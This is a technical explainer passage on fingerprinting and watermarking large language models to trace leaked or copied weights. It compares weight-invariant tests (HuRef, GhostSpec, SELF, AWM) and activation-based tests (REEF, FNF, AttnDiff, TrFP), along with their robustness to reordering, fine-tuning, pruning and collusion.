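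1. The owner uses the query and key matrices, together with the embeddings of selected tokens, to compute a table of numbers that equivalent rewriting doesn't change.
2. The owner picks 50 other rows of the embedding matrix and a secret way of shuffling the entries in each. These choices differ for every recipient.
3. The owner adjusts those rows so that multiplying the shuffled entries by the table gives approximately zero.
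4. To read a mark, the owner puts the suspect's embedding matrix back into the original order and repeats the multiplication with each recipient's secret key. The right key should give results closer to zero than most random keys do.

The mark changes the weights' values, so two recipients' copies no longer compute exactly the same function. The proof that obfuscation removes exact watermarks therefore doesn't apply, and rearranging the weights isn't enough to erase the mark. The changes to the model are small. Llama 3-8B averaged 65.6 on ten benchmarks before marking and between 65.6 and 66.1 afterwards.

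Guo and colleagues detected the mark in every unmodified copy of three models. For one of the models, Gemma-2B, quantising copies with recipient-specific marks to 4 bits reduced detection to 84%. Pruning 30% or more of the weights also reduced detection, but it reduced the models' accuracy too.

For fine-tuning, the researchers calculated the error rates from the share of the 50 marked rows that still gave unusually small results. In a typical case, an owner would find the mark 99.96% of the time, and the chance of wrongly matching any of 100,000 other recipients would be 0.007%. For Gemma-2B, the figures were 98.77% and 0.2%. The calculations treat the 50 rows as independent, though a single round of training could easily affect many of them together.

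Guo and colleagues also assume that the attacker has neither the original weights nor the secret keys. An attacker may know something about the algorithm.

### When recipients combine their copies

Recipients can also work together, which researchers call collusion. They may learn where the marks are by comparing their copies, and averaging the weights may blur the marks until the owner can't read any of them.

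Simple averaging fails on copies that have different arrangements because it mixes units that do different jobs. In the toy network, averaging (2, −1, 3, 5) with (−1, 2, 5, 3) gives (0.5, 0.5, 4, 4). Both copies output 6 at x = 1 and 5 at x = −1, but the averaged network outputs 4 and 0.

Fernandez and colleagues expected colluders to struggle because rearranged copies differ in so many places, but they didn't test this. Luan and colleagues didn't test collusion either, though they moved every unit from its original position so that several recipients can't find unmoved units by comparing copies. They name merging with other models as a possible threat to their mark.

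Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, tested this defence on image generators. They gave each user's copy a different equivalent rewriting in one added part of the model. When they averaged two users' copies of Stable Diffusion v2, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 23 to 79. This defence makes the combined model useless but doesn't identify the colluders, and it protects the owner only if the colluders can't reverse the rewriting.

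Guo and colleagues' copies keep the same arrangement of weights, so colluders can average them and still have a working model. They tested averages of up to eight copies and found that averaging more copies made tracing harder. With one setting on Llama 3-8B, they could still detect all eight colluders, but the limit varied with the settings.

Owners can prepare for averaging by choosing identifiers that still show who contributed after they are mixed. A set of such identifiers is called an anti-collusion code, and a system called DeepMarks applied one to neural networks in 2019. According to *ZK-Trace* (2026), however, its design assumed that the owner could read the marks without error, and it did not limit the risk of false accusation for groups of arbitrary size.

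In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put the mark in the model's answers to secret queries, where an exact rewriting of the weights can't affect it. They gave each copy a random selection of marks from a common pool. With more than 2,048 marks in the pool and about 500 in each copy, they detected groups of three colluders almost perfectly. They also proved that enough marks guarantee identification, and the number an owner needs grows slowly with the number of copies.

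Liu and colleagues tested much larger groups. Their scheme is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. In the standard version, the owner trains four alternative small changes to the attention weights for each of 16 positions, 64 in total, and adds one alternative per position to each copy. This gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the owner can make a copy for a new recipient without further training.

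To read the mark from the weights, the owner first reverses any equivalent rewriting by matching invariants, then estimates how much of each change the suspect copy contains. An intact copy scores about 1 for its own 16 changes and about 0 for the rest. If two recipients with different alternatives at some position average their copies, each alternative scores about one half. From these scores, the owner works out what share of the colluders had each alternative and looks for a group of recipients that matches those shares.

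The table gives the largest groups of colluders that Liu and colleagues could trace in every trial. The first number is for identifying every member, and the second is for identifying at least one.

| Trained changes available | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 192 | 64 / 100 | 50 / 64 | 20 / 20 |

A group of 100 colluders among 100 recipients includes everybody, so the result of 100 is less impressive than it looks, and the results for 10,000 recipients are more informative. Tracing gets harder as the number of recipients grows because more groups could have produced the same mixture, and the owner accuses nobody when the evidence is ambiguous.

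These marks can also make a model less useful because they change what it computes. Across four kinds of task, the marked models kept an average of 96.9% of the original accuracy, but some did worse. On a reading-comprehension test, DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 45.7% to 38.3%.

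## Comparing weights that may have been reordered or rescaled

Copy marks help an owner find out who leaked a model. An examiner who has the weights of two models and only needs to know whether one derives from the other can compare the weights directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, computed as in the two-unit network but over billions of weights instead of four. It fails if somebody has reordered the weights of one model.

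Tang and colleagues measured how badly direct cosine similarity fails. They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B each with reordered copies of itself. They reordered the hidden units of the feed-forward layers in some copies, the dimensions inside the attention layers in others, and the coordinates of the vectors that pass between blocks in others. A last set combined all three changes. They repeated each test with three random orders. Every copy gave the same output as its original, apart from rounding, so a reliable test should score close to 1 each time. The table gives the scores.

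| What the researchers reordered | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Attention dimensions | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Vector coordinates | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| All three | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Tang and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or more as a match. Unrelated models averaged 0.03 in their tests, so by this measure the fully reordered copy of Llama looked unrelated to the original. Reordering hardly affected the other five methods they tested. HuRef, which uses invariants of the weights, scored 1.00 in every test. Four methods that use internal activity (REEF, CREF, AttnDiff and the researchers' own TrFP) always scored at least 0.996. However, three of those four also gave high scores to unrelated models, so passing this test does not show that a method can tell copies from unrelated models.

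Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) got similar results with Llama 2 in *Ghost in the Transformer*. Direct similarity was 0.39 after they reordered the model's feed-forward units and 0.60 after they rotated and rescaled parts of its attention layers.

### Direct comparison of undisguised models

Direct comparison is still a reasonable first check, since many people who build on a published model have no reason to rearrange its weights. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, observed that the direction of a model's weights, which cosine similarity measures, settles during the initial training and then identifies the model. The 2024 version of their paper, *HuRef*, calls the effect of later training negligible. This is true of ordinary fine-tuning: Tang and colleagues measured cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between Llama 2 and three models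 that others had made from it with up to 1.8 billion tokens of further training.

The comparison can also fail when nobody has tried to disguise the model. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reprints earlier measurements in which WizardMath, one of those three models, scored 0.025 against Llama 2 instead of 0.9996. Tang and colleagues lined up corresponding matrices before comparing them, and the earlier researchers may not have done so. Adding a single token to the vocabulary adds a row to the embedding matrix, and if the weights are compared as one long list, that row shifts every later number by several thousand places.

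### Products that cancel a paired change

In the two-unit network, reordering and rescaling changed the weights but not the product of each unit's input and output weights. Transformers have similar products, made from whole matrices.

Let Q and K be an attention layer's query and key matrices. Leaving aside the tokens' positions, the attention score for two tokens with the vectors x and y is the dot product of a query and a key:

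(Qx)·(Ky) = xᵀ(QᵀK)y,

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The score depends on Q and K only through the product QᵀK. If somebody multiplies Q by a matrix C, they have to undo the change in K to keep the score the same, and the two changes cancel in the product:

(CQ)ᵀ(C⁻ᵀK) = QᵀCᵀC⁻ᵀK = QᵀK.

Here C⁻ᵀ is the matrix that reverses Cᵀ.

Suppose Q has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and K has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 1). The product QᵀK then has the rows (3, 0) and (7, 1). It is a sum with one term for each pair of matching rows, so swapping the rows in both matrices only changes the order of the terms. Doubling the first row of Q to (2, 4) and halving the first row of K to (1.5, 0) leaves that pair's term the same. An examiner who compares QᵀK instead of Q and K doesn't have to work out which of these changes somebody made.

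The product does depend on the order of the coordinates in the token vectors. Swapping the two coordinates in the example changes the product's rows to (1, 7) and (0, 3), the same four numbers in different places.

HuRef deals with this by bringing in the embeddings. Let E be a matrix whose rows are the embeddings of some chosen tokens. HuRef's first invariant is

E(QᵀK)Eᵀ.

Each entry now belongs to a pair of tokens instead of a pair of coordinates, so reordering the coordinates doesn't change which tokens it belongs to. In the example, the entry for tokens with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) is 10. After the swap, the vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the entry is still 10. The other two invariants that Zhu and colleagues describe have the same form. One uses the value and output matrices, and the other uses two of the feed-forward matrices.

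Tang and colleagues computed the invariants for 4,096 rare tokens in the last two blocks of each model. That makes 3 × 2 × 4,096² numbers, or about 100 million, whatever the size of the model. They take up 384 mebibytes, while the weights of Llama 2 7B take up about 70 times as much.

HuRef is also meant to let people without access to the weights see resemblances between related models. According to Xu and colleagues, the method converts the invariants into a picture with an image generator, StyleGAN2, and uses a zero-knowledge proof to verify it. This kind of cryptographic proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the owner doesn't have to publish the weights.

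Zhang and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser can choose the tokens so that unrelated models look alike. An examiner can guard against this by fixing the list of tokens before seeing either model, or by using a test that doesn't need such a list.

### Singular values and eigenvalues

A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. Reordering its rows or columns relabels the directions without changing the amounts. In the example, the singular values of QᵀK are about 7.67 and 0.39 before and after swapping the coordinates. An examiner can therefore compare two models' singular values without choosing tokens or knowing the order of the coordinates.

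Light fine-tuning also barely affects the singular values of the product, because it changes the weights little. If training adds a matrix D to the product, no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of D (Weyl's inequality).

Wang and colleagues built a test called GhostSpec on this idea. For every block, it computes the singular values of the query-key product and of the value-output product. It keeps only the larger ones because, according to earlier work the researchers cite, fine-tuning mostly affects the small ones. It then scales each list to run from 0 to 1 and averages the squared differences between the two models' lists. If the models have different numbers of blocks, the test looks for the best way to pair them in order and adds a penalty for each block it skips.

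GhostSpec gave the reordered and rescaled versions of Llama 2 a score of 0.976, the same as a lightly fine-tuned version. On 55 pairs of models, its F1 score was 0.987 out of 1. F1 combines the share of derived models that a test finds with the share of its matches that are correct. But the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on those same 55 pairs, so results on new models would probably be somewhat worse.

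They also applied GhostSpec to the ongoing dispute over whether Huawei's Pangu-Pro-MoE derives from one of Alibaba's models. The closest matches were Qwen2.5-14B and a model fine-tuned from it, while unrelated models such as Llama 2 13B showed negligible similarity. Wang and colleagues call this a potential connection that needs further evidence. They are right to be cautious, because many different matrices have the same singular values, so matching singular values are weaker evidence than matching whole matrices.

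SELF adds a second set of numbers, the eigenvalues of the product taken the other way round, QKᵀ. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it does not change. This smaller matrix, QKᵀ, contains the dot product of every row of Q with every row of K, so the order of the coordinates does not affect it. A paired change turns it into C(QKᵀ)C⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. In the example, QKᵀ has the rows (3, 3) and (0, 1) before the doubling and halving, and (3, 6) and (0, 1) after. The eigenvalues are 3 and 1 in both cases.

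The full fingerprint contains the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight blocks, 4,096 numbers in all. SELF adds up the absolute differences between two models' fingerprints and treats a total below 24 as a sign that one model was derived from the other. When Zhang and colleagues reordered a small model, OPT-1.3B, the entries of its query matrices changed by 2.7 million in total, but the fingerprint changed by only 0.005. Paired changes to the query and key matrices of the first eight blocks changed the fingerprint by 0.026.

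The threshold is less reliable than it looks from those figures. One pruned version of Llama 2 was 23.25 away from the original, just below the threshold, though the closest unrelated model was 34.5 away from its target. The researchers also set the threshold after seeing how far apart their related and unrelated models were.

### The effect of long further training

Training can change an invariant, although an exact rewriting can't. The next table lists six models that others made from Llama 2 7B with very different amounts of further training. The similarity scores come from Tang and colleagues, and the distances from Zhang and colleagues. A higher similarity or a lower distance means a closer match.

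| Derived model | Further training (tokens) | Direct similarity | HuRef similarity | SELF distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.86 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.46 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.928 | 0.463 | 1.21 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.533 | 0.018 | 12.66 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.508 | 0.016 | 12.71 |

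After hundreds of billions of tokens of training, HuRef does worse than the direct comparison it was meant to improve on. The older measurements that Zhang and colleagues reprint are higher for the last two models, at 0.26 and 0.23, but still well below 0.5. HuRef probably does worse because each invariant multiplies four matrices, counting the embeddings twice, so the changes in each one compound. If every matrix kept a similarity of 0.53 and the changes were unrelated, the product's similarity would be only about 0.53⁴, or 0.08.

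SELF also multiplies matrices, but it keeps only the largest singular values and eigenvalues, which training seems to change less. Its distances for CodeLlama and Llemma are about half the limit.

Pruning, unlike reordering or rescaling, removes rows and columns, so the matrices being compared differ in size. For six pruned versions of Llama 2, Tang and colleagues measured a direct similarity of about 0.02 to 0.03 and a HuRef similarity of 0.29 to 0.57.

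### Putting the weights back in order

An examiner can try to undo the reordering and then compare whole matrices, instead of looking for a quantity that reordering can't change. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a test that does this. Three of them had also worked on HuRef.

They started by asking which changes the test would have to undo. They write a matrix in the suspect model as

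W′ = LWR + N,

where W is the original matrix, L mixes its rows, R mixes its columns, and N covers whatever later training or pruning did. If L and R could be anything, almost any matrix could be a rewriting of almost any other, and a comparison would mean nothing. But the suspect has to give output similar to the original's, and that limits the possibilities. Zeng and colleagues derived the limits for the embeddings and for the query and key matrices, the only weights that their test uses.

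Normalisation limits how the columns can change. Each block adds its result to the vector it received, so any change to the vectors has to carry through to the next block. The vectors also pass through normalisation layers, which divide each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Reordering the coordinates or changing some of their signs doesn't affect the root mean square, and multiplying the whole vector by a constant cancels out in the division. Zeng and colleagues prove that these three kinds of change can pass through normalisation, and argue that others generally can't.

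For the rows of Q and K, the limit comes from rotary position encoding, which many models use to account for how far apart two tokens are. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query at position 7 is rotated by 7θ and a key at position 4 by 4θ, their dot product depends on the difference, 3θ. Rotating both by the same extra angle doesn't change that difference, so the test has to ignore such rotations.

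The test must still account for four possible changes to the weights: reordering, sign changes, scaling by a constant and rotation. It recovers the order and signs from the embeddings, then uses a similarity score that scaling and rotation don't affect.

1. The examiner takes the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies. Each column of an embedding matrix now lists one coordinate's values for all of these tokens.
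2. The examiner computes the cosine similarity between every column of one model's embedding matrix and every column of the other's.
3. An algorithm pairs the columns one to one so that the similarities, ignoring their signs, add up to the largest possible total. Mathematicians call this a linear assignment problem. It is the same problem as giving each worker one job so that the total output is as high as possible.
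4. If the two columns in a pair have a negative similarity, the examiner records a change of sign.
5. The examiner applies the recovered order and signs to the first model's query and key matrices.
6. The examiner compares the two models' query matrices, and then their key matrices, in each block with centered kernel alignment (CKA), and averages the results, again ignoring signs.

Suppose, for example, that one model's embedding columns for three shared tokens are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), and the suspect's are (0, −1, −3) and (1.1, 2, 0.1). Pairing them in the order given produces similarities of −0.28 and 0.32, whose absolute values add up to 0.60. Pairing them the other way produces 0.998 and −1, for a total of 1.998. The algorithm chooses the second pairing, and the −1 shows that one coordinate has changed sign. The small differences that training left in the suspect's second column don't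 change the pairing.

CKA is a similarity score between two sets of vectors that ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Here there is one vector for each coordinate of the token vectors, and it lists the weights that connect that coordinate to the query or the key. CKA makes a table for each model with the dot product of every pair of these vectors. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change their dot products, and rescaling them multiplies the whole table by a constant. If S and T are the two tables, the score is

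CKA = H(S, T) / √(H(S, S) × H(T, T)),

where H first adjusts each table so that its rows and columns average zero, then multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Dividing by the square root removes any constant factor. The vectors have to be in the same order in both models, since otherwise the entries of S and T don't correspond. That is why the assignment problem comes first.

Standard CKA has a bias that makes unrelated models look similar, and this is a bigger problem when researchers apply CKA to internal activity. Much of the bias comes from the diagonal entries of the tables, which are each vector's dot product with itself and are large in any model. AWM uses an unbiased version of CKA that sets the diagonals to zero and corrects for the missing entries.

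If the models have different numbers of blocks, AWM solves a second assignment problem to pair up the blocks. The whole comparison takes under 30 seconds on one NVIDIA 3090 graphics card. About 100 tokens shared between the two vocabularies were enough.

### AWM's results on 150 pairs

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 derived models, each paired with its original, and on 90 pairs of independent models. The independent pairs came from ten models with about 7 billion weights and ten with about 13 billion. On a scale from 0 to 100, the independent pairs averaged 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.26 for the larger ones, and none scored above 1.5.

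The researchers report how far each derived model's score is from the average for the independent pairs, measured in standard deviations of those pairs' scores. The table gives the lowest result among the ten models of each type.

| How the model was derived | AWM, lowest of ten | HuRef, lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 355 | 45 |
| Fine-tuning | 343 | 43 |
| Adding images, video or sound | 290 | 22 |
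| Conversion to a mixture of experts | 150 | 4.0 |
| Long further training | 135 | 0.3 |
| Pruning | 12 | 0.3 |

Every derived model scored higher with AWM than every independent pair, so a single threshold separates the two groups. With a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, HuRef found 87% of all the derived models but only half of those that had been further trained for a long time. Direct cosine similarity found 43% overall, and a simpler fingerprint, the spread of the weights in each attention matrix, found 75%. Xu and colleagues note that this spread stays highly stable during training, but an unrelated model can have a similar one.

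Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the longest further training in the test. Alibaba started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens. The resulting model scored 135 standard deviations with AWM and 0.6 with HuRef. The published figures imply an AWM similarity of about 38 out of 100, so the training changed the weights a great deal, but the similarity was still far above that of any independent pair. HuRef can sometimes detect a derived model even when the similarity it measures is low, as with Llemma, which still scored 8 standard deviations. But it could not distinguish Qwen2.5-Coder from an independent model. Some of HuRef's own developers reported this result, so they are unlikely to have run HuRef carelessly.

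Much of AWM's advantage comes from using the unbiased version of CKA. With the standard version, the average dropped from 356 standard deviations to 18 for fine-tuned models and from 269 to 14 for pruned models.

AWM's weakest case was Llama-3.2-1B, at 12 standard deviations. Meta made this model by pruning a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, then training it further using the larger model's output scores. The 12 standard deviations correspond to a similarity of only about 4 out of 100, compared with 1.5 for the closest independent pair. That independent pair was roughly four standard deviations above the average, which would be very unlikely among 90 pairs if the scores followed a bell curve. An examiner therefore can't use the bell curve to convert 12 standard deviations into a probability, and 90 pairs are too few to establish a very low false positive rate.

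It is also hard to say which of the newer tests is best. GhostSpec, SELF and AWM each did better than older methods in their own developers' experiments, but none of the three studies compares its method with the other two.

### What a low score can't rule out

A test can cancel only the changes that its designers thought of. Zeng and colleagues applied four kinds of change (reordering, changes of sign, constant scaling and rotation) to five well-known models, and AWM gave a similarity of 100% every time. The researchers had already derived these changes in theory, so the experiment confirms that the test works as designed, but it doesn't show that the list of changes is complete.

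The derivation also assumes that the suspect's output is still similar to the original's, that a change to the vectors carries through each part of a block in turn, and that this change leaves the attention scores as they were. The researchers prove that the changes on their list are possible, but they rule out others mainly with examples and general arguments. A thief who found an exact rewriting outside the list, or who accepted a somewhat worse model, might get a lower score.

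Zhu and colleagues found that copies of Llama 2 could evade all three of HuRef's invariants without any change in output. Their own alignment test still detected the copies.

A high score on these tests is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. A high score on whole matrices is hard to explain without shared weights, although it doesn't show who copied whom, and both models could derive from a third. A low score may mean that the models are independent, or that somebody trained the suspect for a long time, pruned it heavily or rewrote its weights in a way the test doesn't correct for. An examiner who still has reason to suspect copying should try a test that depends on different features before clearing the model.

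## Comparing internal activity on the same inputs

If comparing the weights gives a low score, an examiner can also run the same texts through both models and compare the vectors that flow through their blocks. An exact rewriting leaves these vectors unchanged or only rearranges their coordinates, and long further training can change them much less than it changes the weights. The weights of Llemma and Llama 2 had a direct similarity of only 0.51, but Tang and colleagues got a score of 0.998 when they compared the two models' activity with a method called REEF.

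The examiner can also compare activity between models of different sizes. Llama 2 7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, but two pruned versions of it use 2,560 and 2,048, so their vectors can't be matched entry by entry. The examiner can instead measure how similarly each model represents every pair of texts. A probe set of 200 texts then gives a 200 by 200 table of similarities for every model, regardless of the length of its vectors.

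CKA, which AWM applies to weights, can compare two such tables. Each entry is now the dot product of the vectors that a model produced for two probes. If K is the first model's table and L the second's, the score is again

CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)),

where H is the same centered sum of products as before. A score of 1 means that the two centered tables are identical except for a constant factor.

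Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced CKA for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They explain why CKA ignores rotation and reordering of the coordinates but not every reversible mixing of them. They proved that a measure that ignored all such mixing would give the same result for any model with at least as many coordinates as probes, so it would be useless with 4,096 coordinates and 200 probes.

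### REEF, FNF and AttnDiff

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies CKA directly to the vectors. It compared the models' activity at the 18th block on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. With Llama 2 7B as the reference model, the average CKA score across all blocks was 0.96 for models derived from it and 0.24 for unrelated models.

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses independent component analysis, a technique it borrows from brain imaging, to find groups of coordinates that tend to be active together. It averages each group's activity at each token to get a sequence of values, then checks whether a group's sequence in one model rises and falls in step with a group's sequence in the other. With 64 groups in each model, there are 4,096 possible pairs, and the score is the highest average correlation among them.

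FNF worked well on pruned models. Liu and colleagues used four methods to remove half the weights from two models, and the pruned versions still had FNF scores between 0.50 and 0.97. One of the methods reduced the CKA scores to 0.28 and 0.001. For four pairs of models from different developers, FNF gave 0.17 to 0.38, while CKA gave 0.68 to 0.91.

A middling FNF score is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.58 against Qwen1.5-7B, 0.54 against Qwen2.5-3B and 0.46 against Qwen2.5-1.5B. Liu and colleagues treat models from one series as related, but a developer may train each size from its own random starting weights. If Alibaba did so, the scores above 0.5 are false positives under the strict definition of an independent model.

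*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models' attention responds when one word in a prompt changes. It uses 60 pairs of prompts, such as a statement that parallel lines never intersect and one that they always do. For each attention head, the method measures how the new word changes the amount that each token contributes to the others, then keeps the three largest singular values of that change. It compares the two models' lists of values using CKA. The paper reports scores above 0.98 for derived models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones, but the separation was less clear in a larger test of 36 derived and 33 unrelated models. A threshold of 0.25 caught every derived model, but only 82% of the matches were correct, which implies that eight unrelated models were wrongly matched.

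### The bias in CKA

Those eight matches would have been eight false accusations. Most problems with activity-based tests are false positives like these, and CKA itself causes some of them. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random vectors, with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. Their CKA score should have been close to 0, but it was 0.976.

The cause is the diagonal of each table. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the entries off the diagonal are comparatively small in both tables, and CKA counts this shared pattern as agreement. For n samples with d dimensions, the diagonal entries are about d and the others about √d in size, which gives roughly

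CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n).

With d = 8,192 and n = 200, this comes to 0.976, the value that Tang and colleagues measured. By the same formula, an examiner would need more than 150,000 probes to bring the score down to 0.05. Using the unbiased version of CKA, as AWM does, is much easier. With that version, the same random data scored 0.001.

Activity in real models is less affected, because it varies mainly along a limited number of directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) relates CKA's chance level to this number, the effective dimension, rather than to the number of coordinates. When Tang and colleagues ran REEF on 14 real models, the correction lowered the average score of unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646.

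Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer a more general check in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffle the order of one model's probes, so its rows no longer correspond to the other model's, and recompute the score. Repeating this many times shows how high the score can get by chance. They also warn against reporting only the best-matching pair of layers. Two models with 32 blocks each have 1,024 pairs of blocks, and the highest score among them is likely to be high even if the models are unrelated. REEF avoids this problem by fixing the block in advance, but FNF runs a similar risk by choosing the best of 4,096 pairings.

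Shuffling tests only whether the two models' activity is related, not whether one model is a copy of the other. Two language models that learned English separately will both represent a medical question more like another medical question than like a line of code, so they can easily pass the test without sharing any weights.

### Similarity between independently trained models

Tang and colleagues used the corrected version of CKA to measure how alike seven models are, none of which was derived from another. The models included Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. These scores are all well above 0.5, the threshold below which REEF treats two models as unrelated.

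The researchers then replaced all the weights with random ones and repeated the test. Most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, with an average of 0.46. Much of the similarity was therefore there before training, perhaps because texts that share words start out with similar vectors in any transformer. Training raised it further. Tang and colleagues think models trained on similar text for similar tasks come to represent it in similar ways.

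Kornblith and colleagues recommended CKA because it could match up the layers of networks trained from different random starts, which older measures had failed to do. They also found that wider networks learn more similar representations. CKA is therefore useful for studying what networks learn, but an examiner needs a measure that is low for networks with different random starts.

REEF's scores for related and unrelated models overlap. Tang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same seven models. Even after correction, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was more similar to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its instruction-tuned version (0.674), so no threshold can classify both pairs correctly.

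Zeng and colleagues had found the same problem a year earlier, when they ran REEF on the 90 independent pairs they used to test AWM. On a scale from 0 to 100, pairs of smaller models averaged 42 and pairs of larger models averaged 47. In their published scores, 31 of the 90 pairs were above 50 and 17 were above 80. With a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, REEF found only 30% of the derived models, while HuRef found 87%. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports poor separation for REEF on 29 pairs. The standardised gap between related and unrelated scores was 1.3 for REEF and 14.4 for the paper's own test on weights.

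These results look hard to reconcile with the average of 0.24 that REEF's developers reported for unrelated models. Much of the difference is probably because they compared every model with Llama 2. In Zeng and colleagues' test, Llama 2 7B scored no more than 37 against the six models outside the Llama family and its imitations. Other pairs without any Llama model scored much higher, such as Baichuan and MPT at 84, but REEF's average leaves out such pairs.

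The results for OpenLLaMA, which its developers trained from scratch with Llama's architecture, are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues cite its low similarity to Llama 2 as proof that REEF can separate such models, and Liu and colleagues measured 0.42 against the chat version of Llama 2. But Zeng and colleagues measured 95 out of 100. An examiner who got that last result might wrongly accuse the developers of theft.

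The choice of probes may be part of the reason. REEF's developers found a gap of about 0.8 between derived and unrelated models with TruthfulQA, but only about 0.5 with ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about social groups. SELF's developers, Zhang and colleagues, compared Llama 2 with seven unrelated models on five probe sets and concluded that REEF's dependence on the probes leads to severe false positives. As with HuRef's tokens, the examiner should choose the probes before seeing any scores.

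REEF may still help an examiner decide where to look. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes a test in which REEF ranked the possible parents of 22 suspect models. The true parent came first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. A ranking is useful if the true parent scores higher than the other candidates, so it matters less that they all score high. But the list has to include the true parent, and REEF would rank some candidate first even if the suspect model had been trained independently.

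### Measuring the path through the model

Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how far each block moves the vectors, rather than comparing the vectors at any one block. Two models may reach similar representations by different steps, but a derived model inherits its steps from the original.

Write h₀ for a token's vector before the first block and hₗ for its vector after l blocks. The next block's update is d = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ. TrFP records three numbers for each block:

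- the size of the update relative to the vector it changes, |d| / |hₗ|;
- how much that relative size has changed since the previous block;
- the distance travelled from the start, |hₗ₊₁ − h₀|.

Suppose a vector starts at (3, 4), then moves to (6, 8) after one block and to (6, 3) after the next. The first update is (3, 4), which has the same length as the starting vector, 5, so its relative size is 1. The second update is (0, −5), also of length 5, but the vector it changes has length 10, so its relative size is 0.5, a change of −0.5 from the first. The distance from the start drops from 5 to about 3.2 because the second update partly undoes the first.

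Reordering can't alter these numbers. If somebody reorders the hidden units of a feed-forward layer or the dimensions inside an attention layer, the block's output and its update stay the same. If they reorder the coordinates of the vectors themselves, every vector is reordered in the same way. Swapping the two coordinates in the example gives (4, 3), (8, 6) and (3, 6), and the second update becomes (−5, 0). Its length is still 5, because a length is the square root of a sum of squares, and a sum is the same in any order. Changing the sign of a coordinate doesn't affect the length either, because its square stays the same.

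To turn these numbers into a fingerprint, the examiner takes four steps.

1. The examiner runs 200 probes through each model and records the last token's vector before the first block and after every block.
2. The examiner computes the three numbers for every probe at every block.
3. At each block, the examiner subtracts the average over all the probes, then divides each kind of number by its overall spread. What remains is how the model treats each text differently from the rest. This step also cancels any uniform scaling of the vectors.
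4. The examiner matches the two models' blocks by relative depth, computes the cosine similarity of the three numbers for each probe at each matched position, and averages the results.

For Llama 2 7B, the fingerprint has 32 × 200 × 3 = 19,200 numbers and takes up 0.07 mebibytes.

### TrFP's results on 56 models

Tang and colleagues tested TrFP on the same seven families, with eight models in each. They compared each family's base and instruction-tuned models with every other model, giving 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The threshold for a match was again 0.5. CREF, an earlier method that Tang and Wu helped develop, compares how models respond along directions that stand for particular concepts. The direct comparison of weights covers fewer pairs because it can't handle the quantised models.

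| Method | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs cleared | Average score, related pairs | Average score, unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weight comparison | 91.7% | 100% | 0.906 | 0.034 |
| HuRef | 93.9% | 100% | 0.933 | 0.003 |
| REEF | 100% | 0% | 0.889 | 0.728 |
| CREF | 100% | 2.1% | 0.898 | 0.692 |
| AttnDiff | 100% | 28.6% | 0.988 | 0.751 |
| TrFP | 100% | 100% | 0.887 | 0.248 |

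REEF wrongly classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related, and AttnDiff did so for 480 of them. TrFP made no mistakes, but the 0.5 threshold favors it over the other methods. HuRef's unrelated pairs averaged 0.003, so an examiner could set its threshold far below 0.5 and would probably find some of the related pairs it missed. AttnDiff's related pairs averaged 0.988, so a threshold of 0.9 might correctly exclude many more unrelated pairs. The 672 pairs also come from only seven families, so they repeat the same 21 family comparisons.

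In a second set of tests, the researchers used models that had been changed more heavily. They compared Llama 2 7B with six pruned descendants, three other models with their quantised versions, and one merged model with its three parents. The next table gives the average scores, with the unrelated pairs from the main test for comparison.

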